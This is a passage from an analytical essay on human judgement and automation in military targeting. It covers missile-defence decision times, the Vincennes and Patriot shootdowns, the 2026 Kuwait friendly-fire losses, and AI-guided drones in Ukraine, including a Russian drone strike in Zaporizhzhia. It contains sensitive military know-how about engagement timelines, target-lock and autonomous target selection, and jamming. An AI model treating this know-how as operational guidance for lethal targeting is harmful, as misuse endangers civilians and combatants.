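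Removing the earlier human checks also changes the last one, because the officer who authorises the attack then relies on a file that no analyst has examined. Lowrance and colleagues propose to prevent a queue for approval by letting several officers give it and by passing targets from busy staffs to less busy ones. An officer in another headquarters, though, will probably know less about the area.

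No experiment supports the design yet, and the proposal calls for one as the next step. It also suggests that a later version could learn when to involve people by being rewarded or penalized according to whether a human had to correct its past decisions. This would be risky if people had stopped checking carefully, because the system would count a lack of corrections as success. A more modest part of the proposal looks more useful. Analysts would regularly search some of the raw images without cues from the software, since this is the only way to find targets it has missed. This would also give them the manual practice that Bainbridge recommends.

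Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tested a related idea in a computer simulation. Their imaginary case is the planning of a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city, where the attack might also cut hospital data links. In their model, the machine's authority grows with the operator's trust and the pair's shared awareness of the situation, and shrinks with uncertainty. The rate of change is 0.45 times trust plus 0.35 times shared awareness minus 0.25 times uncertainty. With starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, authority rises at a rate of 0.18.

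For the first half hour of simulated planning, the machine gained trust and authority, and the balance between military advantage and civilian harm stayed marginally acceptable. Then trust collapsed faster than the model's controls could reduce the machine's autonomy, and its authority fell abruptly. Maathuis and Cools chose the equations and coefficients themselves, so the result follows from their assumptions and is not evidence about real planning staffs. It does show how an adaptive scheme could bring back Bainbridge's problem by suddenly returning the work to people when conditions have become too uncertain for the machine.

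Staff may not follow such a scheme. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people were content to let a computer assign the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Commanders who count on automation to relieve staff at the busiest moments would need them to do the opposite.

### Machines as trained animals

The adaptive schemes assume that numbers such as a confidence score can show when to rely on a machine. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, would instead rely on people's familiarity with the machine. He compares opaque military systems with assault dogs. A dog's reasoning is hidden from its handler and it may disobey, but the handler has trained with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood likewise wants each system to have dedicated handlers rather than mere users.

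The handlers would be present while engineers trained the system. They would see the data and the early mistakes, and would try to trick or break the system themselves. In the field, an officer could order them to use the system for a task, but they would have to judge whether its use was lawful there and halt the strike if not. Afterwards they would help the technicians diagnose faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks this would also settle who is responsible for a mistake, just as a dog's handler is responsible after deciding to take off the muzzle.

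The proposal deals well with one weakness of current practice, which is that soldiers often see a system only once it is finished. It also separates two kinds of trust that a confidence score combines. Wood, drawing on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, distinguishes trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A system may find and hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Another that holds back in doubtful cases may look less reliable but deserve more trust.

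The comparison with dogs has limits, several of which Wood sets out himself. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, unlike one dog's bad decision. Machines don't get frightened, but an enemy can jam them or corrupt their training data, and the warning signs are different from a dog's. Handlers may also grow too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

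There are other reasons to doubt the comparison with dogs. A software update can change a classifier overnight, as a dog would not change, so much that last month's experience misleads its handler. A dog handler usually sees what the dog sees, while the operator of a long-range weapon may see nothing of the target. And a system that proposes hundreds of targets leaves no time to sense that something is wrong. Wood calls his account a sketch and reports no trial with real teams, so it is hard to tell how far to trust a handler's feelings about a system. Making handlers responsible for every outcome could also mean blaming them for mistakes they could not realistically have foreseen.

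### Whether a clean division exists

Fitts's list, the ten levels and the handler with the dog all rest on the assumption that the person's part can be separated from the machine's. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who study how people and technology shape each other, dispute this. They argue that agency, the capacity to act and make a difference, arises from the whole arrangement of people, equipment, procedures and institutions, and is not a fixed quantity to be divided between person and machine. On this view, a weapon's "autonomy" always depends on work that people do elsewhere.

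In a target-list program, analysts label the images that train the classifier, and the classifier then determines which images later analysts see. Under the scheme of Lowrance and colleagues, the false detections that analysts find would go back into the training data as examples of what to reject. After a few rounds, the software's output reflects many human judgements, and the software has partly shaped the analysts' sense of what a target looks like. There may then be no good way to say whether an analyst or the software recognised a particular lorry.

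Engineers can accept much of this. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves said that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it. But a navy still has to decide who sits at the console and how to train them, and that requires some division of tasks, even an imperfect one. Bainbridge gives a reason for making the division explicit. Citing earlier work on shared control, she warns that operators who don't know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, run into the same trouble as human teams that haven't settled who is responsible for what. This trouble is more likely when the work of people and machines is entangled.

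The engineers' reply is a convincing defence of using stages and levels as design tools, but it doesn't justify treating the approving officer as the person who recognised the target. The officer's approval shows who could have stopped the attack. To find out how the target was identified, an investigator would also need to know what the software had filtered out and what the officer examined before agreeing.

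## When there are only seconds to respond

An officer who must approve an attack within seconds can examine almost nothing before agreeing. In missile defence, simple arithmetic shows roughly how many seconds there are. The defender's radar detects a missile at one distance, and an interceptor has to meet it at a shorter one. The equipment uses up part of the time the missile takes to fly between the two. The radar needs several observations to form a track, and the interceptor has to leave early enough to reach the meeting point. A person can have at most what remains:

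time for a person = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ missile speed − time to form a track − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship a few metres above the sea. The curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is 27 km away. The crew want to hit it at 5 km. Forming a track takes 8 seconds, and an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second takes 8.3 seconds to fly 5 km. The equipment therefore uses 16.3 seconds of the time the missile takes to fly the 22 km between detection and interception.

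| Attack | Time from detection to intercept | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 73.3 seconds | About 57 seconds |
| One missile at 900 m/s | 24.4 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| Four missiles together at 900 m/s | 24.4 seconds | About 2 seconds each |
| One missile at 900 m/s, detected at 54 km | 54.4 seconds | About 38 seconds |

These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular ship. The third row assumes that one person has to decide about each missile in turn. Tripling the missile's speed leaves the person a seventh of the time, because the equipment still needs 16.3 seconds. At about 1,350 metres per second, the person has no time left to decide. Detecting the missile at twice the distance, for instance with a radar on an aircraft, gives the person nearly five times as long.

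Even these figures overstate the time available to decide. The person first has to notice the alert and understand it, and a crew that wants time for a second shot in case the first misses has to take it from the same few seconds.

### Where automatic defences came first

Active protection systems on tanks, such as Israel's Trophy, detect an incoming rocket by radar and destroy it just before it hits. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.8 seconds. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting, which leaves too little time to judge what is coming. The crew therefore makes its decision earlier, by switching the system on.

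Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. It can search, track, fire and check for a hit without an order for each shot. If its radar picked up a 900 m/s missile at 5 km, the missile would reach the ship in 5.6 seconds, and the gun needs some of that time to start tracking it and for its rounds to arrive. C-RAM is the land version, and its operators certify incoming shells they can't see.

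Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, has a much longer reach, and its crews can choose how much to automate. They can order each engagement themselves, or enter rules about a track's speed, height and course and let the system fire at any track that fits unless someone intervenes. Such a rule is a target profile that the captain can change as conditions change. A rule that suits a missile attack in the open ocean could be disastrous near an airport.

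Navies accepted full automation for attacks that leave only seconds to respond because they often had no defence without it. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automated Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired.

Automation is also easier to tolerate when it defends a ship against missiles, which have nobody aboard. There are usually few civilians at sea, and Phalanx covers only a small zone around the ship, so the crew can mostly know what else is in it. But C-RAM guns have fired over cities, where falling fragments can hit people, and the blast from a tank's active protection can injure nearby soldiers or passers-by. The crew or the system may also mistake an aircraft with people aboard for a missile.

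### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988) is the US military's report on the shooting. The released version includes a long endorsement in which Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains and defends the captain's decision.

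That morning Vincennes and the frigate Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats at close range. One of the cruiser's guns had jammed, and at one point a full turn at 30 knots tilted the ship sharply. Meanwhile the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield that Iranian F-14 fighters had been flying from. It flew towards the two ships inside a civilian air corridor, though three or four miles from the centre line. Flight 655 was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of a possible threat.

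His crew misidentified the aircraft. The airliner's transponder was sending an ordinary civilian code, but an operator also received a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced that the contact was an F-14. According to Crowe, the operator had set his equipment to check the codes of aircraft at the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved away. In that day's atmospheric conditions, the equipment may have picked up a different aircraft's reply. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

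The crew then misread the aircraft's height. Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Soon after, a member of the team reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others also believed this, though perhaps not independently. The airliner was actually climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The recorded data showed that the radar had measured the height correctly, and the investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the error.

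Crowe argues that neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. It was also getting closer and not answering warnings. He may well be right that no single correction would have stopped the ship from firing. But his defence also shows how little could have, since the ship treated an unknown aircraft as hostile until it proved otherwise. The only proof available in those minutes was a radio reply from a crew that probably didn't know a battle was going on below.

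Crowe had a stake in what he was judging, since he had given the public the first account of the shooting. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared that account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was outside its usual corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles per hour, but Fogarty found that it was inside the corridor, climbing, and flying at between 400 and 475.

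When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that they blamed sailors who misread the data, not Aegis. This is accurate but incomplete. Aegis's sensors worked, and it was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. However, its displays did not present the correct measurements in a form that a frightened crew could easily use. Crowe recommended that the large displays show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and that engineers improve them for rapid decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators.

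Captain Rogers had several times the 57 seconds that the formula gives for a slow missile, and his crew still misidentified the aircraft. More time helps if people use it to get independent evidence. The crew of the Vincennes mostly used it to repeat one operator's early identification, which matched what they expected after intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the Fourth of July.

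Whether an automatic mode would have done better depends on the profile someone would have had to write for it beforehand, probably with the same fears in mind. If the profile had required the aircraft to be descending, the system would have spared the airliner, because the radar showed it climbing. The system would have shot it down sooner under a rule that covered any unidentified aircraft that approached without replying.

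### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

Fifteen years later, a machine made the error and people accepted it. Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry.

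The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, appeared on their screen, heading straight at them. They sent a coded challenge to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They then had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer had classified the Tornado from its flight path and the lack of a transponder reply. The computer's profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because it covered many types from around the world, and the Tornado matched it when the aircraft began to descend. The board thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so the crew had no reason to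 think anything was wrong.

The operators had few ways to check the machine. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler type of challenge that all coalition aircraft were using. Planners had also drawn up the routes for returning aircraft without accounting for where the Patriot batteries were.

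Training made matters worse. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising general types of threat more than spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. The crew did what the army had trained them to do, which makes "deferred to the machine" a fair description but a rather unfair criticism. (Experiments on why operators defer to machines come later.)

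The crew had a one-minute deadline only because the machine had classified the object as an anti-radiation missile. Waiting could have killed the crew if the classification was right, but there was no deadline if the object was a Tornado on its way home. The machine's mistake therefore also created the urgency that discouraged anyone from checking it. Similarly, time was short on Vincennes only if the contact was an attacker.

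An aircraft's failure to answer a challenge misled both crews, who took it as evidence of hostility. A missile never answers, but a broken transponder or a pilot listening on another frequency can also explain the silence. The strength of this evidence depends on how often friendly and civilian aircraft fail to reply, which a crew under pressure is unlikely to know.

Less than two weeks after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. A Patriot unit has little time to study an incoming ballistic missile, so the classification again made waiting seem dangerous. The second shooting makes it harder to attribute the Tornado's loss to a freak combination of a faulty transponder and missing radios.

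After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit display a warning for any transponder failure. These checks happen before anyone is under time pressure, and they would have protected the Tornado better than reminding Patriot crews to think carefully in the one minute they had.

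### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Friendly fire occurred in Kuwait again on 2 March 2026, when three US F-15E fighters went down during the war with Iran. This time a human pilot probably made the mistake. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

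Early reports blamed missiles fired from the ground. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. According to the retelling of that account in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), a single pilot fired three missiles. Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets flying towards them.

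They had reason to be nervous. The previous morning, roughly 21 hours before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a US Army report that found no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The soldiers had received an all-clear about twenty minutes before it hit.

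Something similar happened before the Vincennes shooting. After the missiles hit Stark, the US Navy revised its rules of engagement and told captains they didn't have to wait to be shot at. This was a sensible response to a failure to fire, but it made firing by mistake more likely. People who have just failed to stop an attack tend to require less evidence before firing, much as an engineer might lower a classifier's threshold, but they may do it without noticing.

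The Kuwait losses still have no full explanation. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reported that Kuwait had opened its own investigation alongside the American one. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that specialists who examined images thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, but that the reasons for the misidentification remained unclear. The 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. Neither government seems to have published its findings by early December.

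If the press accounts are right, a trained pilot, not an automatic weapon, fired at three allied aircraft despite procedures meant to prevent it. Nobody outside the inquiries knows whether he saw the jets or only radar returns, whether the transponders were working, or whether a controller told him to fire. The case is good evidence that having a person in the cockpit doesn't guarantee recognition, but the reasons recognition failed remain unclear.

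The US Navy has published much more about a similar mistake of its own. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two F/A-18s returning to an American aircraft carrier, according to Task & Purpose. It destroyed one, but both crew members survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found the shooting entirely avoidable. The rapid series of mistakes in the final minutes followed a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures. By the time commanders realised that the target might be friendly, it was too late to stop the attack.

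These cases don't all point to the same remedy. The airliner might have been saved if people had made better use of the machine's data, and the Tornado if they had doubted the data more. Time pressure can prevent people from recognising a target or lead them to misidentify it with confidence. An armed force that requires human approval to address the first problem may end up with the second instead, unless the person approving has a separate source of evidence and enough time to consult it.

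### Physical deadlines and chosen ones

People often cite missile defence to argue for faster decisions elsewhere in war, so it matters what sets a deadline. One test is to ask what would happen if the person deciding took another five minutes. A missile approaching a ship would hit it, whereas an empty barracks would usually still be there and the attacker would have lost only five minutes.

Many military deadlines fall between these cases. A rocket launcher may drive away before an officer has finished checking it. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, the deadline is physical, and the people in the town suffer if the officer misses it. If it is only changing position, the officer's side loses a chance to strike that may come again. The two situations can look the same on a screen, and staff who call both "time-sensitive" may give both the same brief check.

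Other deadlines come from the tempo commanders choose. Commanders largely choose the pace of a bombing campaign, as they did in the American campaign over Iran in 2026. A high tempo can have military value, because an enemy under constant attack has less chance to recover or hide. But that value comes from the campaign as a whole, and it rarely depends on hitting a particular building before someone has checked who is inside. The formula above does not support a commander who is short of time because he has planned more strikes than his staff can examine.

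The fear of a faster enemy is harder to assess. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that if a state's survival depends on autonomous technology, the state will surely use it, even if that means taking people out of the loop. This prediction is plausible, but to justify removing people from a given decision, someone still has to show that survival depends on making that decision faster. This is easy to show for a ship under missile attack. It is much harder for an army choosing which warehouses to bomb, where choosing the right target matters more than choosing quickly.

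If one side automates its responses because it expects the other to do so, the other side has more reason to automate too. Both then have less time to discover that an alarm was false, and neither has gained much of a lead. A state can't always avoid this by holding back on its own, because the enemy's missiles will still fly just as fast. But it can limit automation to defences where the speed of an attack really does leave only seconds to respond, and many of those, like Phalanx, only shoot down incoming threats.

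Jensen and Sharp themselves give the best-known example of a person who resisted an urgent alarm. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and rated the information as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, declined to report an attack, and there were no missiles. Real missiles would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to respond. As with the Tornado, the deadline existed only if the machine was right, and Petrov used some of the time to question whether it was. One case is weak evidence of how often people would resist such an alarm, and Petrov could have been wrong.

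Jensen and Sharp want states to build ways for people to re-enter the loop and override an autonomous weapon when something unusual happens. They recognise that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is normally right. They also want states to penalise those who intervene without justification, but excuse anyone whose intervention was reasonable at the time. A court could apply that distinction fairly, but an operator with a minute to act may remember only that overruling the machine could lead to punishment. With four fast missiles and two seconds for each, an operator would have little chance to use an override at all. Crews therefore have to make most of their judgements before an attack, when they can still switch the whole system off or exclude a certain height and direction because friendly aircraft are due there.

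Even a physical deadline usually depends partly on earlier choices. Crowe attributed Captain Rogers's short decision time to geography, writing that Aegis could not lengthen it because the ship was so close to an airfield. But commanders had sent the ship there, and it had then closed in on the gunboats. The Patriot crew could have done more with their minute if their radios had arrived before they did.

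Navies can also accept more risk to the ship to give the crew more time. In the earlier example, the crew planned to hit a missile flying at 900 metres per second when it was 5 km away, which left them about 8 seconds to consider it. If they plan to hit it at 2 km instead, the missile takes 27.8 seconds to reach that point and the interceptor takes 3.3 seconds. Subtracting the interceptor's flight time and 8 seconds for the track leaves a person about 16 seconds, twice as long as before. But the crew lose most of their chance of a second shot, and debris from a successful interception may still hit the ship. Few captains would accept that for a missile in mid-ocean. Near a busy air corridor, where the track might be an airliner, the extra 8 seconds could be worth the risk.

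## When the radio link fails

A drone pilot may have several minutes to study a target and still lose sight of it just before the attack. Both armies in Ukraine fly small drones that send video to the pilot and receive commands by radio. A jammer blocks these signals with radio noise. The video breaks up or the drone stops responding, and the pilot can no longer check the target or call off the attack.

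The link tends to fail towards the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to the enemy's jammers and often so low that trees or buildings block the signal. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, jamming along the front is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Engineers have responded with terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Ukraine's machine-vision drones as an adaptation to Russian jamming and lost signals. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part.

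Russia was the first to make wide use of drones that avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which also keeps the pilot's picture intact. Its forces also relay signals from drone to drone. Both methods let a human keep identifying targets, though a cable limits how far and how freely a drone can fly. Onboard software also appeals to armies because a drone without a control link does not give away its operator's position.

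### From target lock to machine selection

The most common form of terminal guidance is target lock. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. A pilot flew a drone with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The system can take over for the last 500 metres.

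Here, only the pilot recognised the target. The software tracked the car from one picture to the next, which doesn't require identifying whose car it is. But the pilot's judgement starts to go out of date once the software locks on. At 25 metres per second, a round figure for a small drone, 500 metres takes 20 seconds. In that time the driver could get out with his hands up, or another car could pull alongside, and if the link has failed, nobody can respond. This kind of risk is not new, since an artillery shell can't be called back either.

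Software can also search the camera's picture and propose targets for the pilot to confirm. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says Ukrainian forces keep this step more for safety than for ethical reasons. In one case, the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded they couldn't delegate such decisions to a machine.

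In the most autonomous arrangement, the operator names an area and a kind of target, and the software picks the object.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the software does | When the link can fail without stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted throughout | Finds and recognises the target, steers to it | Keeps the drone stable | Never |
| Target lock | Finds and recognises the target | Follows that object and steers to it | After the lock |
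| Software proposes | Checks the proposed object and confirms it | Finds and classes candidates, then steers | After the confirmation |
| Software selects | Chooses an area and a target profile | Finds, classes and attacks an object | Any time after launch |

Recognition passes to the machine when the software is allowed to attack an object that no person has picked out. When a person picks the target, they at least have a chance to notice that the lorry in the picture is an ambulance. Without that step, the software still detects and classifies objects, but nobody judges the status of the one it attacks.

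A drone can in effect choose its own target without anyone intending it. If the vehicle it has locked onto disappears behind trees, the software may lock onto a similar one that comes out. The pilot would have to be watching to notice the switch, and may have lost the video feed by then.

Target lock solves the jamming problem only if the link lasts until the drone is close enough to lock onto the target. If the software can lock at 500 metres and the picture fails at 300 metres, the pilot has had 200 metres of flight in which to lock. If the picture fails at 2 kilometres, the drone must fly another 1,500 metres before it can lock, and by then the pilot can't see what is in front of it. Without the picture, the pilot can't confirm a target proposed by the software either. The army can extend the link, increase the lock's range, give up the attack or let the software choose the target. Semafor's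 *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

Jamming therefore explains target lock well but machine selection only partly. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, gave NPR a different reason for letting software choose targets. He argues that Ukraine loses if Russia uses AI to make decisions in microseconds while Ukraine relies on human control that takes minutes or longer. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in selling drones, and his company's own demonstration weakens his argument, since the pilot chose the car and the software flew the rest of the way on its own. Letting software choose would save only the time spent choosing, which matters for some fleeting targets but much less for a fuel depot.

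### What terminal guidance does to the hit rate

Makers and ministries have published encouraging numbers, but there seems to be no independent measurement from combat. The Fourth Law claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, according to Hindustan Times. If the hit rate doubled and the cost rose by 20 per cent, the cost of drones per hit would fall by 40 per cent (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). Even a 25 per cent rise in the hit rate would cover the extra cost, so an army would have good reason to buy the module even if the company's claim were greatly exaggerated.

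The best-described test is one that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026 with Brave1, the country's defence-technology cluster. As *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports, drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

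Drones with very different hit rates could pass this test. One that hit only half the time would have an even chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts. Six passes out of seven suggest that most did better than that, but the published results don't give the hits for each company. They also don't mention jamming, decoys or civilian traffic, so they are a poor guide to performance at the front.

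The ministry also announced that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That number would have risen just as much with an unchanged hit rate if Ukraine had used ten times as many guided drones. In all these figures, a hit means reaching the object that the drone was following, so a guided drone that strikes the wrong lorry still counts as a hit. Better guidance may spare bystanders from drones that miss, but it can't correct the pilot's choice of target.

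### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six Russian Molniya drones, which are small, mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft, flew towards Zaporizhzhia without emitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that one drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

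Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation, describes the Ukrainian specialists' evidence that software was choosing the target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so specialists could view its stored terrain images and read the code specifying which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Those objects reportedly included propane tanks.

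Reporters could check only part of this. Officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computer inside each. The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, so for that drone readers must rely on officials whose country is at war with the one they accuse.

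The missing antenna and the radio silence make it very unlikely that a pilot was steering, but they don't show that the drone chose its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent. The terrain images show how the drone could navigate when jammers block satellite signals. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the same method in the V2U, another Russian drone, which compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. Navigating this way doesn't require choosing a target either.

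The list of object types is the strongest evidence, because a drone sent to a fixed point would not need it. The list shows what the software could attack, but not what it had selected, if anything, before the drone hit the wall. The press accounts mention no record of what the software selected during the flight, and the propane tanks are the investigators' best guess at the target.

The broader claim has some support from outside Ukraine's government. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia. He added that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). His comments make the investigators' account more plausible but don't establish what happened on 6 July.

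According to Tom's Hardware, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told the *New York Times* that nobody had previously documented a case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Some headlines went much further, including Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), which declared that a machine had decided to kill civilians for the first time. Bondar's claim covers only documented cases involving Russian drones. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, have killed civilians for generations.

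Earlier cases could easily have gone unnoticed. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with target lock and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could look for this difference only because a computer had survived and was unencrypted. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that allowed one kind of drone and banned the other would have the same difficulty telling them apart.

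The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, so better target recognition would not have saved them. If the drone had cleared the building, better recognition would only have made it more likely to find the propane tanks, which could have exploded and killed others. A pilot with a working video feed might have seen the building in time, though piloted drones crash into buildings too.

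The most important human decision came before launch, when someone chose a petrol station in a city as the target and sent a group of drones that nobody could call back. Whatever the software did when the drones arrived, people had already accepted the risk to anyone living or sheltering nearby. They also had to judge whether the station was a military objective, for instance because it supplied troops.

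The larger the area the software could search, the more freely it could choose a target. If it could attack only within the station's forecourt, people had selected the site and the software chose among the objects there. If it could attack any propane tank it passed on the way, the operators had specified only a type of target and the part of the city where the software could attack it. The published evidence doesn't establish which was the case.

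### Ukrainian claims and the Libya report

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine has also used weapons that select their own targets. According to Tom's Hardware, he told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that in 2026 Ukraine tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Fedorov said no civilians died in the Crimean attacks. Meduza also found no reports of deaths there, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the territory is occupied and no operator was watching.

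In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* about a test from two years earlier. He was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator flew to the front, set to attack whatever they found in a particular area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the test.

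The drones sent back no video, so anyone who knew the result must have learned it some other way. Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy both date autonomous killings to 2024, but they may be describing the same event. The only human judgement was about the area, and if Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the profile made no allowance for wounded soldiers or those trying to surrender, who are found at the front even when every civilian has left.

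Fedorov argues that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible because this saves Ukrainian soldiers' lives, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. This is a strong case for drones but a weaker one for letting software select targets, since a remote pilot is already some distance from the enemy. Machine selection would save more soldiers' lives mainly if it let fewer pilots do the same work or kept them further back.

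Some reports of autonomy concern the timing of an attack rather than the choice of target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* account in which three drones flew towards a Russian position and their software decided when to attack. That timing can matter a great deal if civilians are passing.

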